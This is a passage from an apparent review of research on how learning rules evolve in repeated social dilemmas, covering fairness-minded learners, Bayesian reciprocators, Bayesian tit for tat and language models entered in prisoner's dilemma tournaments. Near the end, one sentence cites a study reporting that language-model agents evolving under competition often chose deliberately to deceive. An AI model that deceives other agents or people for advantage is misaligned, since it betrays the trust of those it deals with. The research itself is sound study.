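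In the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, McAvoy and colleagues simulated 100,000 pairs with random starting strategies and let each pair learn until neither player had changed its strategy for 10,000 steps. Only about 6% of pairs of selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation, and nearly all the others ended in mutual defection. When one of the two players used FMTL, more than 99% of pairs reached full or nearly full cooperation.

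Simulations that start with two permanent defectors show where the difference comes from. Two selfish learners never leave this starting point. Cooperating with a permanent defector lowers a player's payoff, so a selfish learner rejects it. The learner also rejects changes that leave its payoff the same, which rules out the neutral drift that helps evolving populations leave defection.

If one of the defectors uses FMTL, learning takes a different course:

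1. Both players earn 0, so the FMTL learner works on efficiency. Suppose it draws a candidate that cooperates after 10% of mutual defections. Against a permanent defector this means cooperating in about 9% of rounds, which costs the learner 0.09 and gives the partner 0.18. The total has gone up, so the learner accepts.
2. The selfish partner keeps defecting, because cooperation would not yet pay.
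3. The gap is now 0.27 and ω has dropped to about 0.02. The learner turns to fairness and cuts back the cooperation that its partner exploits.
4. Each accepted candidate also changes p_CC and p_DC, the learner's responses to a partner that cooperates. These responses have no effect on payoffs while the partner always defects, so they can drift upwards by chance.
5. Eventually the learner rewards cooperation enough for the selfish partner to gain by cooperating. For a learner that reacts only to its partner's last move, this happens once its reciprocity exceeds the c/b threshold given earlier, here 0.5. The partner then cooperates more, both payoffs rise, and the FMTL learner can return to efficiency.

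The FMTL learner loses payoff in the early steps and recovers it later. The final strategies vary widely, but most have p_CC = 1. With these payoffs, a partner has no reason to leave mutual cooperation if the learner's p_CD and p_DD add up to at most 1 and p_DC is at most 2(1 − p_CD). If the learner is more forgiving, a selfish partner can exploit it. This creates a payoff gap, and the fairness objective then makes the learner less forgiving.

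The selfish learner earned at least as much as its FMTL partner in every game that McAvoy and colleagues studied. FMTL therefore has to succeed as tit for tat did, by earning a high average payoff without outscoring any partner.

### How long the players have to learn

The competition runs on two timescales. In the short run, players use fixed learning rules to revise their strategies against a fixed partner. In the long run, the learning rules spread or decline under replicator dynamics, depending on what their users earn after n learning steps. FMTL can invade a selfish population if an FMTL learner earns more against a selfish partner than selfish learners earn against each other. It can keep selfish learners out if two FMTL learners each earn more together than a selfish learner earns against one of them.

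In the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, the result depends on the learning horizon as follows.

| Learning horizon | Can FMTL invade? | Can selfish learning invade? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under about 20 steps | No | Yes | Selfish learning takes over |
| About 20 to 60 steps | No | No | Either rule can hold, depending on the starting shares |
| Over about 60 steps | Yes | No | FMTL takes over |

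With a short horizon, the choice between the learning rules is itself a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would earn more if all used FMTL, but each player does better by learning selfishly. An FMTL learner helps its partner during its first steps, and selection acts before the partner has had time to respond.

With a long horizon, pairs of selfish learners earn less than 0.1 each on average because so few of them cooperate, while both players average close to 1 if at least one uses FMTL. FMTL can therefore spread quickly even if it starts with 0.1% of the population. Its advantage shrinks as it becomes common, because the remaining selfish learners then mostly play against FMTL learners and also earn close to 1. The last selfish learners should disappear slowly, and in a small population they could sometimes return by chance.

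The thresholds also depend on how the model scores a learning rule. The score includes only what players earn with the strategies they have after n steps, not what they earned while learning. If selection acted on the running total, FMTL would have to make up its early losses and would probably need more than 60 steps. It may need fewer steps if players interact only with their neighbours in a network, because neighbours tend to use the same rule and FMTL pairs do better than selfish pairs.

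### Where selfish learning holds its ground

McAvoy and colleagues repeated the comparison in other games, including stag hunts, snowdrift games and the hero game. In the hero game, both players do best when they make different moves, and the one who cooperates gets the larger payoff. The table shows the percentage of pairs that ended close to the highest possible total payoff.

| Game (R, S, T, P) | Two selfish learners | One selfish, one FMTL | Result with a long horizon |
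|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game (1, −1, 2, 0) | 6% | Over 99% | FMTL takes over |
| Prisoner's dilemma where taking turns is best (3, −1, 9, 0) | 5% | Over 99% | FMTL takes over |
| Prisoner's dilemma where taking turns is worst (4, 0, 5, 3) | 3% | 20% | FMTL takes over |
| Stag hunt where taking turns beats mutual defection (5, 1, 4, 2) | 63% | 90% | FMTL takes over |
| Stag hunt where taking turns is worst (4, 0, 3, 2) | 38% | 60% | FMTL takes over |
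| Snowdrift where mutual cooperation is best (3, 0, 4, −1) | 25% | 98% | FMTL takes over |
| Snowdrift where taking turns is best (3, 0, 9, −1) | Over 99% | Over 99% | Almost no difference |
| Hero game (1, 3, 2, 0) | Over 99% | Over 99% | Almost no difference |

Selfish learning survives in the last two games because selfish pairs already reach the highest total. Two selfish learners in the hero game often settle into fixed roles, with one earning 3 a round and the other 2. Which learner gets which role is random, so a selfish learner averages 2.5 over many partners. An FMTL learner gets its partner to take turns and also averages 2.5. With FMTL, over 99% of pairs reach a fair outcome, compared with 32% of selfish pairs. This gives FMTL no advantage, because replicator dynamics depend only on average payoffs.

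Fairness even slightly lowers payoffs in the snowdrift game where taking turns is best. A few FMTL pairs stop at mutual cooperation and get 3 each, when taking turns would give them 4.5 each. FMTL also takes longer to settle in both games, so selfish learning has a clear advantage at shorter horizons. Selection on average payoffs therefore favours fairness only where it helps players reach a higher total.

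FMTL helps least in the version of the prisoner's dilemma where taking turns is worst. In that game, the players' total payoff falls from 6 under mutual defection to 5 if one of them starts to cooperate, so the efficiency objective gives no reason to leave mutual defection. Even two FMTL learners can get stuck there. Pairs with an FMTL learner do better than selfish pairs only because they are less likely to reach mutual defection. Axelrod's payoffs avoid this problem because the total rises from 2 to 5 when one player starts to cooperate.

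### Testing each component alone

FMTL combines two objectives, and McAvoy and colleagues tested whether it needs both. They paired selfish learners with learners using each of three other rules in the donation game, again with b = 2 and c = 1.

Each act of cooperation adds b − c to the players' total payoff, whatever the partner does. A learner that values only efficiency, meaning this total, therefore tends to cooperate unconditionally, and a selfish partner does best by always defecting. In most runs, the selfish learner exploited its partner in this way.

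A learner that values only fairness avoids exploitation, but it has no incentive to leave mutual defection, which is already fair. The players' payoffs were usually equal and often low.

A learner that combines fairness with selfishness tries to raise its own payoff when both players earn about the same, and otherwise tries to narrow the gap. Against a selfish learner, it did about as well as another selfish learner would have. When both players defect, their payoffs are equal, so it pursues its own payoff and does not cooperate first.

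Valuing efficiency leads an FMTL learner to offer cooperation, and valuing fairness leads it to withdraw the offer from a partner that only takes. This withdrawal resembles tit for tat's retaliation, except that FMTL responds to a difference in payoffs and changes its strategy, whereas tit for tat changes only its next move.

### Rules that were not in the competition

Even if one learning rule beats another, a third might beat both. McAvoy and colleagues describe one such candidate, a coercive learner that requires its payoff to be twice its partner's and increases their combined payoff only when that condition is met. Against selfish learners in the same donation game, it averaged a payoff of 1.18 and its partners averaged 0.59. An FMTL learner gets about 1 from a selfish partner, so the coercive rule should spread faster than FMTL in a selfish population.

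McAvoy and colleagues did not enter the coercive rule in an evolutionary competition. It would probably share the weakness of the extortionate strategies described earlier, because two coercive learners cannot each earn twice as much as the other. It might also do poorly against FMTL. In simulations with a fixed strategy set to gain three times as much as its opponent, selfish learners came to cooperate fully but FMTL learners did not (people in an experiment also held back). An FMTL learner earns less in that match by refusing such terms. Whether refusing helps in a population depends on how many players are coercive and whether those players can adapt.

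For most games, McAvoy and colleagues also helped FMTL by trying 100 values of σ and keeping the one that gave it the highest payoff against selfish learners. The chosen values ranged from 0.01 to 1. They report similar results with σ = 0.25 in every game, so this tuning probably matters little.

More basically, the learner must be able to tell whether a change would raise the total payoff or narrow the gap between the players, so it needs some information about its partner's payoff, which a selfish learner does not. It also needs a suitable measure of fairness. Suppose X's cooperation gives Y a benefit of 2, Y's gives X a benefit of 5, and each player loses 1 by cooperating. Mutual cooperation then gives X a payoff of 4 and Y a payoff of 1, which ordinary FMTL treats as very unfair. McAvoy and colleagues wrote a version for such games that measures how much payoffs would change if the players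 swapped strategies. By this measure mutual cooperation is fair, and the new version reached it with a selfish partner in over 99% of runs.

The main competition included only memory-one strategies, and players made no errors in their moves. With a longer memory, a selfish learner might exploit FMTL in ways that a memory-one strategy cannot, and FMTL might find better defences.

### Selfish learners with many partners

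Selfish learning fails in these experiments because the pairs are fixed. *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin, 2021) compares fixed pairs with populations in which learners change partners after every learning step. The study used 1,000 selfish learners, Axelrod's payoffs and memory-one strategies. Each learner changed its strategy slightly in the direction that most increased its own payoff against its current partner. In fixed pairs, the average payoff ended just above 1, the payoff for mutual defection. With random partners from the whole population, the average fell at first but eventually reached 3, which means everyone had learned to cooperate.

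The same thing happened when learners tested random nearby strategies, much as in the FMTL study. In a prisoner's dilemma where taking turns is best, the population learned to take turns. This worked reliably only when groups were fairly large, though there was no simple size threshold.

This limits the case for FMTL. If selfish learners who keep changing partners already reach full cooperation, FMTL cannot raise the total, and the competition between the rules should be nearly neutral, as in the hero game. That study included only selfish learners, so it did not test this directly.

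A large population does not guarantee cooperation either, as Wolfe and Plotkin found for selfish learners with equal learning rates. The outcome in their simulations depended mostly on how much reciprocity was left when forgiveness had collapsed. Changing the learning rates from that point on did not change the outcome, since populations with varied rates still reached generous tit for tat after everyone was given the same low rate, and populations with equal rates still ended in defection after being given varied ones.

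### Other ways of learning

Local search may also make selfish learning look worse than it is. McAvoy and colleagues point to earlier simulations in which selfish players who made only small changes were more likely to end in mutual defection than players who could jump to any strategy. They also proved that if all of a selfish learner's probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, some small change will raise its payoff unless it is already playing a best reply. A selfish learner can therefore get stuck short of a best reply only at the edges of the strategy space, which is where always defect is found.

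Selfish learners that choose among complete strategies can do much better. Geng and colleagues simulated learners that assigned a probability to each of many strategies that respond to the partner's last move, and raised the probability of those that earned most against the current population. Starting from equal probabilities, the learners shifted first to always defect, then to tit for tat, then to generous tit for tat. After that they cycled between generous tit for tat, always cooperate and a strategy that does the opposite of its partner's last move, and cooperation stayed close to 100% throughout the cycle.

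FMTL's advantage seems to carry over to imitation. McAvoy and colleagues simulated 100 players who copied others, with small errors. Selfish imitators preferred strategies that would earn them more, while FMTL imitators preferred those that would raise the total payoff or narrow the gap between players. Average payoffs rose with the number of FMTL imitators, and a selfish imitator would always have gained by switching to FMTL. But valuing efficiency alone also raised everyone's payoffs here, although it had failed in fixed pairs. One likely reason is that selfish and FMTL players can copy each other's strategies, so each kind can benefit from what the other discovers.

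### Noisy learning

A learner can evolve away from strict payoff maximisation without caring about its partner's payoff. The learners that Couto and colleagues studied all try to increase their own payoffs, but in a snowdrift game their sensitivity to payoff differences, β, can stop rising as they evolve.

In one of their snowdrift examples, a noisy learner can end up earning more than a less noisy partner. A player earns 1.5 by defecting against a cooperator and 0.1 by cooperating with a defector. Each player earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. Suppose a noisy learner with β = 2 is earning 0.1. When it next reconsiders its move, it switches to defection with probability 0.45, because it has only 0.1 to lose. Both players now defect. If the partner has β = 16 and reconsiders next, it switches to cooperation with probability 0.83, and the noisy learner earns 1.5. The noisy learner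 would now lose 0.5 by switching back, so it does so with a probability of only 0.27. The partner, now earning 0.1, would switch to defection with probability 0.17, so it tends to stay in the worse role for longer than the noisy learner would.

With these two values of β, each player does best when its sensitivity to payoffs is the opposite of its partner's. Responding noisily to payoffs is an advantage only while others respond more reliably.

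Noisy learners also have an advantage in a few prisoner's dilemmas, those where a player gains little by defecting against a cooperator compared with what it loses by cooperating against a defector. A player that occasionally cooperates makes its partner more likely to cooperate too, and the benefit can exceed what the player loses by cooperating.

Couto and colleagues did not assume that sensitivity has any inherent drawback, so noise benefits a learner only through its effect on the partner. They also found finite sensitivities in some three-player games, and in some games under each of four other learning rules, so the result probably does not depend on one particular rule. However, most of these games were not repeated games with reciprocal strategies, where FMTL has its main advantage.

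### When selection favours less prosocial learning

Selection can also push a learner's objectives in the opposite direction from FMTL. *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* (McNamara, Dall and colleagues, 2024) studies reinforcement learners that compete in small groups. It begins with five players who repeatedly choose between two actions. Each player's payoff is the number of others who chose the other action. If everyone chooses at random with equal probability, each player averages 2. If one player instead always takes the second action while the other four learn, the learners adjust until both actions give them the same payoff. This happens when they take the second action a third of the time. The learners still average 2, but the player who always takes the second action averages 2.67.

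A learner that responds only to its true payoffs can therefore be exploited. McNamara and colleagues then let selection change how learners value their rewards. In one game, each member of a group of ten either searches for food or waits to share what others find. The learners evolved to value food found by others about 11% more than the same amount they found themselves. At that level, mutants with either a stronger or a weaker bias did better than the rest, so selection could split the population into different types of learner.

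*Learning leads to bounded rationality and the evolution of cognitive bias*, an earlier paper on joint projects such as two parents raising young, found a similar bias. Its learners don't account for how partners respond to their contributions, because those responses come too slowly. They can evolve to overestimate the cost of contributing, and so contribute less.

The foraging model differs from FMTL mainly in what others learn from a player's behaviour. When one member of a foraging group searches less for food, the others learn to search more, so selection favours a bias towards taking. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a selfish learner comes to cooperate only if its partner rewards cooperation and withholds help after defection. FMTL can produce such conditional strategies, but the foraging learners learn only how often to take each action, so they cannot make their help depend on what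 a particular partner did.

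## A learner that values only partners it believes are like itself

A player can also infer each partner's motives and help only some partners. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) built such a player, the Bayesian Reciprocator, in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*. It values a partner's payoff to the extent that it believes the partner follows the same rule. "Theory of mind" is the ability to infer others' beliefs and desires from their actions, which the Bayesian Reciprocator does using probabilities. It became the most common type under a wide range of conditions.

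### Regard in proportion to belief

The Bayesian Reciprocator chooses the move with the highest utility in the current game. For player i, utility is

Uᵢ = πᵢ + Σ Bᵢⱼ · πⱼ

where the sum covers every other player j. Here πᵢ is the player's own payoff, πⱼ is player j's payoff, and Bᵢⱼ is i's belief, between 0 and 1, that j has this same utility function. At a belief of 0 the player considers only its own payoff, and at 1 it gives the partner's payoff as much weight as its own.

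Selection still depends only on πᵢ, so the competition meets the condition of no built-in altruism. The player's help is proximate prosocial behaviour because the partner's payoff directly affects the player's choice, but the player helps only partners it believes are like itself. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call this player a "parochial cooperator".

Suppose a player can give up 1 so that its partner gains 3, or keep what it has. For a Bayesian Reciprocator that believes with probability B that its partner is like itself, giving has a utility of 3B − 1 and keeping has a utility of 0, so it gives when B exceeds one third. It will give up more as B rises, up to 2.7 for the same gain of 3 when B is 0.9.

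A Bayesian Reciprocator updates its beliefs about a partner's type by Bayes' rule. After each move, it multiplies its belief in each type by the probability that this type would have made that move, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The other two types in the basic competitions are a selfish player, which values only its own payoff, and an altruistic player, which always values everyone's payoff equally. A Bayesian Reciprocator starts with a belief of 0.5 that a partner is of its own type and 0.25 for each of the others.

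Players also make mistakes, choosing at random with probability 0.025. With two possible moves, a player who means to give therefore keeps with probability 0.0125. Suppose Alice moves first and keeps. A Bayesian Reciprocator or an altruist would have done this only by mistake, so Bob multiplies their weights of 0.5 and 0.25 by 0.0125, which leaves about 0.006 and 0.003. A selfish player would almost certainly have kept, so its weight stays close to 0.25. After rescaling, Bob's belief that Alice is a Bayesian Reciprocator is about 2.5%, so he will keep on his turn.

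The same move can lead to different conclusions after different histories.

| Alice's move | Bayesian Reciprocator | Selfish | Altruistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any move | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Gives on the first move | 66% | under 1% | 33% |
| Keeps on the first move | 2.5% | 96% | 1% |
| Keeps after Bob refused her without cause | 66% | 33% | under 1% |
| Gives after Bob refused her without cause | 2.5% | 1% | 96% |

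In the last case, Bob concludes from Alice's kindness that she is an altruist, so he stops valuing her payoff and chooses to keep from then on. This probably helps cooperation last. A Bayesian Reciprocator exploits unconditional cooperators once it recognises them, so they cannot spread and let defectors in as easily as they do in a tit-for-tat population.

### Avoiding endless beliefs about beliefs

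To interpret a refusal by Alice, Bob needs to know what she believed about him. If she had good reason to think him selfish, a Bayesian Reciprocator in her place would have refused too. But her belief about him depends on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on without end. Some approaches stop this reasoning at a fixed depth. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues object that the number of models a player needs still grows exponentially, and that the resulting beliefs can be unstable.

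Their solution is to assume common knowledge, meaning that Alice and Bob have seen the same events and each knows that the other has. Bob then assumes that Alice believes what an outsider would believe after seeing those events. Alice reasons the same way, so one shared set of beliefs replaces the whole hierarchy.

This lets two Bayesian Reciprocators recover from a mistake:

1. Alice means to give on her first move but keeps by accident. Bob's belief in her drops to 2.5%.
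2. Bob keeps on his turn. Alice knows what her move must have looked like, so she expects a refusal from a Bayesian Reciprocator. Her belief in Bob rises from 50% to 66%.
3. Alice gives. Bob knows that she had no reason to refuse him, so her gift is what he would expect from a Bayesian Reciprocator, and his belief in her returns to 50%.
4. Bob gives, and cooperation continues.

The accident leads to only one retaliation, unlike with tit for tat. If Alice had given once before her mistake, Bob would not retaliate at all. Her gift would have raised his belief to 66%, and the refusal would only return it to 50%, still above one third. The learner therefore forgives a partner with a good record more than a new one. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare this to the importance of first impressions among people.

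### Games that change every round

Most strategies in earlier competitions were rules for a single game. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues wanted a test of general cooperation, so they wrote the Game Generator, a program that creates a new decision each time. One player becomes the decision-maker and can either do nothing or choose from a list of options, each of which costs it c and gives another player c + b. The number of options, the costs and the benefits vary at random, and half the games include a third player. The options have no labels such as "cooperate", so tit for tat and similar strategies cannot take part.

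The variety also helps players infer what kind of partner they have. In the fixed game above, a Bayesian Reciprocator and an altruist who never make mistakes will both keep giving to a cooperative partner, so Bob cannot tell them apart. In the Game Generator, Alice may be able to give up 4 so that Bob gains 5. An altruist accepts, since the total rises by 1. A Bayesian Reciprocator that is 66% sure Bob is also one refuses, because it values his gain at only 3.3. Over 20 interactions, Bayesian Reciprocators usually recognised selfish partners within a few moves but took longer to distinguish altruists from their own kind.

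The evolutionary competitions used a Moran process with 10 players, an error rate of 0.025, and the three types described above. Selfish players won when each pair played fewer than three rounds. With three or more rounds, the Bayesian Reciprocator was the most common type and average payoffs rose. In nine-round games, it stayed ahead of selfish players when the error rate was below 0.3. Higher error rates required longer games, because errors make each move weaker evidence of a player's type. The Bayesian Reciprocator also beat a player that tried to keep its total payoff equal to its partner's.

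These games favour cooperation. The average cost was 1 and the average b was 5, so a typical gift delivered six times what it cost. At that ratio, a Bayesian Reciprocator gives even if it assigns only a one-in-five probability to its partner being the same type. Success after three rounds might not carry over to games with smaller gains.

Theory of mind alone does not make a player cooperative. *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind* (Qi and Vul, 2020) describes an earlier competition with changing payoffs. It included tit for tat and players that gave a fixed positive, zero or negative weight to the opponent's payoff. Some of these players could infer the opponent's weight from its moves. When every game was a prisoner's dilemma with varying payoffs, tit for tat took over. When any game with two players and two moves could occur, tit for tat died out first, and a selfish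 player that could infer its opponent's weight took over. That player uses its inferences only to predict what the opponent will do, while the Bayesian Reciprocator also uses them to decide how much it cares about the opponent.

### Reputation from observed play

Players who never meet twice cannot reward or punish each other directly, but they can learn about one another by watching. The Bayesian Reciprocator needs no new rule for this, because Bayes' rule applies equally to moves it only observes and moves that affect it. A player who refuses a trustworthy partner loses standing with everyone who watches. Refusing a player known to be selfish improves a player's standing, because a Bayesian Reciprocator would also have refused. Helping a known selfish player marks the helper as an altruist.

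Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this by letting each pair play only once and varying the chance that everyone saw a given move. Selfish players won when most moves were private, but the Bayesian Reciprocator won when enough were public. Watching others also made altruists easier to identify, because they kept helping players whom everyone knew to be selfish. When the researchers combined repeated play with observation, more repeated play made up for less observation, and vice versa.

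The results depended strongly on the kind of error. If enough moves were public, cooperation survived even when over 20% of moves were mistakes. But when observers misread moves, selfish players took over at an error rate of 7.5%, even though every move was public. After a mistaken move, everyone sees the same thing and updates their beliefs the same way. After a misreading, beliefs diverge, but each player still assumes that the others saw what it saw.

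For example, suppose Carol misreads a gift from Dan as a refusal and then refuses to help him. Everyone else saw Dan's gift, so they regard Carol's refusal as unprovoked and stop helping her. She cannot see why, and concludes that they are selfish. The common-knowledge assumption makes it easy to recover from an ordinary mistake, but here it leads to a breakdown of cooperation between Carol and everyone else. Pitliya et al. (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, criticise a different family of cooperation models for making the related assumption that all players share the same model of the world.

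### Against the classic strategies

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used the prisoner's dilemma to compare the learner directly with older strategies. They used populations of 100 and seven opponents: always defect; always cooperate; tit for tat; generous tit for tat; win-stay, lose-shift; an extortionate strategy designed to gain twice as much as its opponent; and Forgiver, which defects once after its partner exploits it, then cooperates again.

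| Game | Most common cooperative strategy without the Bayesian Reciprocator | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Both players move at once | Win-stay, lose-shift | Bayesian Reciprocator |
| Players take turns | Forgiver | Bayesian Reciprocator |

Always defect still won when games were very short, errors were very common or the benefit of cooperating was barely above the cost. Under some conditions between these extremes, the older strategies lost to always defect but the Bayesian Reciprocator established cooperation. The older strategies stopped sustaining cooperation once the error rate passed 0.1, while the Bayesian Reciprocator still won at two to three times that rate. It used the same settings in both versions of the game. The results also held when the opponents included every memory-one strategy that makes no random choices.

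This is good evidence that the Bayesian Reciprocator handles noise well, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from inferring motives. The Bayesian Reciprocator uses the whole history of a match, while every opponent looks back only one round. Comparing it with a player that has a longer memory but no theory of mind, such as the friendly rival CAPRI, would be a better test. The opponents also included only one version of generous tit for tat, which forgives 66% of defections. That is about the most a player can safely forgive when b = 3 and c = 1, and too much when b is only twice c.

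### What the design assumes

The Bayesian Reciprocator starts with a probability of 0.5 that its partner is its own type, so it opens by cooperating whenever the benefit is more than twice the cost. In the prisoner's dilemma there were eight types, including the Bayesian Reciprocator itself. With a prior divided equally among them, it would have opened by cooperating only when the benefit was more than eight times the cost. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report that their results hold for other prior weights. However, they chose the prior to encourage cooperation at the start rather than letting selection produce it, and they leave a learned prior to future work.

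A second advantage is that the player's prior covers exactly the types in the tournament. When it considers whether a partner plays tit for tat, it uses a correct model of tit for tat. It also knows the error rate. A real newcomer would have to discover these things or inherit them from ancestors who had met the same opponents.

Players also lose no payoff for the computation their strategies require. The learner needs a separate set of beliefs for each group of players who have seen the same events. This is manageable when all moves are private or all are public, but when some are public and some private, the number of groups can reach 2ᴺ in a population of N. That is about a thousand groups for 10 players and a billion for 30. Reducing payoffs to account for this computation would help simpler strategies, especially in short games where the gains from cooperation are small.

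More sophisticated reasoning may bring no advantage even when it requires no extra resources. In *Theory of Mind*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) used evolutionary game theory to compare players with different depths of theory of mind. They found that cooperation favours players with less depth, and argue that this can explain why people's theory of mind is limited without assuming that a deeper one would take more biological resources.

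### What a mimic could do

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues write that the Bayesian Reciprocator's behaviour is a signal that "cannot be faked or imitated without adopting it". They expect a few defections to expose a false cooperator. This is true of the selfish players in their competitions, which never give when giving would lower their own payoff. It is less clear for a player that is not one of the known types.

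Suppose a mimic alternates between giving and keeping, starting with a gift, in the game where giving costs 1 and yields 3. The gift raises a Bayesian Reciprocator's belief that the mimic is like itself from 50% to 66%. The refusal that follows lowers it back to 50%, because a gift and an unprovoked refusal are equally strong evidence about selfishness, in opposite directions. The Bayesian Reciprocator gives every time because its belief never falls below one third.

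The table shows the average payoffs in a long match, leaving out mistakes and counting one decision by each player as a round.

| Payoff to the row player | Against Bayesian Reciprocator | Against mimic | Against selfish player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Reciprocator | 2 | 0.5 | about 0 |
| Mimic | 2.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Selfish player | about 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

A mimic earns more than a Bayesian Reciprocator whether its partner is a mimic or a Bayesian Reciprocator, so mimics can invade and take over. Selfish players can then replace the mimics, and Bayesian Reciprocators can later return if enough of them appear together. The population may therefore cycle, as populations of simpler strategies do. A mimic that stopped giving to partners who never gave would be harder for selfish players to displace.

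The mimic could do even better in the Game Generator. The Bayesian Reciprocator's update depends on which option each type would choose, not on how much is at stake. A mimic could give when giving would reduce its payoff by 1 and refuse when giving would reduce it by 5, and the small gift would still make up for the refusal in the Bayesian Reciprocator's beliefs.

The weakness lies in the list of types more than in Bayesian inference. After a long run of alternating gifts and refusals, none of the three types is a plausible explanation, but Bayes' rule only compares them with one another, so the learner's belief doesn't change. If the Bayesian Reciprocator also considered a fourth type that gives at random half the time, with a prior probability of one in a million, it would stop giving to the mimic after five gifts and five refusals. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest flexible priors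 that could let the learner discover new types. This would address the problem, although a mimic could still adapt to whatever types the new prior covered.

Their competitions in the Game Generator did not test this because each entrant maximised its utility in the current game alone, so no selfish player gave early to gain later. André (2010), in *The Evolution of Reciprocity*, asks whether reciprocity depends on "social types" or "social incentives". The Game Generator tests only social types, since its selfish players cannot respond to incentives in future rounds. Learning agents may well discover tactics such as giving early to gain later. *Evolving Deception* (2026) found that language-model agents evolving under competition often deliberately chose to deceive.

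### Bayesian tit for tat

*Inferring to C or not to C* (Patra, Sengupta and colleagues, 2023) introduced Bayesian tit for tat, a related strategy for the donation game that infers how a partner behaves but not its motives. The strategy assumes that its partner has two fixed probabilities of cooperating, one after the strategy cooperates and one after the strategy defects. At first it treats every pair of probabilities as equally likely. After each round it updates these beliefs and adopts the most likely pair as its own strategy for the next round. It doesn't consider the partner's payoff, so it reciprocates without valuing the partner.

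Its main weakness is that it does poorly against copies of itself. Each copy's first move is a coin toss. If both cooperate, each infers that the other is cooperative and they keep cooperating. If both defect, they keep defecting. If their moves differ, they behave roughly as if they cooperated at random half the time. Patra and colleagues estimate from these three cases that two copies earn only half the payoff of mutual cooperation. With b = 3 and c = 1, each copy earns 1 per round, whereas two Bayesian Reciprocators would each earn almost 2 if mistakes are rare, largely because their prior leads them to start by cooperating.

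On the same rough estimate, a permanent defector earns 0.75 against Bayesian tit for tat, which is less than the 1 that Bayesian tit for tat earns against a copy of itself. Defectors therefore cannot invade, though Bayesian tit for tat cannot invade a population of defectors either. An unconditional cooperator earns 1.25 against Bayesian tit for tat and can invade, after which the two strategies coexist. In the 2023 study, a variant that cooperates less than it expects its partner to cooperate resisted a wider range of opponents when the benefit of cooperation was low, while a variant that cooperates more than it expects its partner to did better when the benefit was high.

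People may reason in a similar way. *Neural implementation of computational mechanisms underlying the continuous trade-off* (2022) fitted eighteen models to people's play in a repeated game. Their cooperativeness matched a Bayesian model in which players predict the partner's next move and reciprocate it. That model is closer to Bayesian tit for tat than to the Bayesian Reciprocator, because players predict the partner's behaviour and not its reasons.

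Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games*, extended the strategy to a game with two states. Cooperating yields ten times its cost in the good state and twice its cost in the poor state. If either player defects in the good state, the game moves to the poor one. They compared three rules for returning to the good state: both players must cooperate, at least one must cooperate, or the return is automatic.

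Bayesian tit for tat resisted permanent defectors under all three rules. When both players had to cooperate to return to the good state, it could be invaded by always cooperate and by a strategy that plays tit for tat in the good state and always cooperates in the poor one. Patra and colleagues attribute this to the same low payoff when copies of Bayesian tit for tat play each other. It was less vulnerable when the opponents made their usual first moves instead of tossing a coin, since mutants could then coexist with it but not replace it.

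They also started populations of 100 from permanent defection and let new strategies appear. Cooperation reached much higher levels when Bayesian tit for tat was among the possible mutants, especially when the good state returned automatically. If one cooperator was enough to restore the good state, the gain was small unless Bayesian tit for tat appeared more often than other mutants. To isolate the effect of Bayesian tit for tat, however, they left out every strategy that plays tit for tat or always cooperates in the good state. This excluded the reciprocators that might have established cooperation without it and the two strategies that could invade it.

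## Language models in evolutionary tournaments

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues decided how the Bayesian Reciprocator would value its partners, but nobody directly decides this for a language model, a program that learns from text to produce text. Its play depends on its training and on its prompt, the written instructions it receives. Researchers have entered language models in evolutionary tournaments in two ways. In one design, the model sees the match history and chooses every move. In the other, it writes a strategy before the tournament begins, and a program based on that strategy plays all the matches.

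### Models that choose every move

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments of the first kind. Six of them entered one OpenAI model and one Google model against ten classic strategies, among them tit for tat, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift. Each began with 24 agents, two of each type, and had five phases. In each phase, every agent played every other agent once, with Axelrod's payoffs. After each round, a match had a fixed chance of ending of 10%, 25% or 75%, which gives expected lengths of about 10, 4 and 1.3 rounds. The prompt gave the model the payoffs, this chance and the moves so far, and instructed it to maximise its total score. The model then wrote a short rationale and chose to cooperate or defect.

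Between phases, the number of copies of each type changed according to its average score per move:

new copies = old copies × (type's score / average score)²

Squaring makes selection harsher. A type that scores 10% above average grows by 21% instead of 10%. But copies come in whole numbers, so rounding cancels the effect of small differences in score. A type with two copies gains a third copy only if it scores about 12% above average, and loses one only if it scores about 13% below. A final adjustment that keeps the population at 24 can override these thresholds.

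The older pair of models was GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the newer pair was GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how many copies of each were left in the fifth phase.

| Tournament | OpenAI model | Google model | Most common type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, 10% chance of ending | 2 | 2 | Win-stay, lose-shift (6) |
| Older models, 25% | 2 | 2 | Tit for tat (3) |
| Newer models, 10% | 3 | 2 | Bayesian program (7) |
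| Newer models, 25% | 2 | 2 | None (all types kept 2) |
| Newer models, 75% | 0 | 16 | Google model (16) |
| Newer models, 10%, random player added in each phase | 2 | 3 | Bayesian program and generous tit for tat (4 each) |

The Bayesian program is much simpler than the Bayesian Reciprocator. It estimates which of four standard strategies the opponent is playing and plays the best response to it.

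In the seventh tournament, each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round. The tournament started with four copies each of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the Bayesian program and a random player. Gemini and the Bayesian program finished with six copies each, Claude with five and GPT-4o mini with three. The random player died out. All five language models used in these tournaments are now several generations old.

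Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of the core conditions only once, and match lengths were random, so a difference of one or two copies could easily be luck. They describe the 25% condition as an "equilibrium sweet spot" because the populations hardly changed. Rounding probably explains much of that stability, since it keeps every type at two copies unless scores differ by more than about a tenth.

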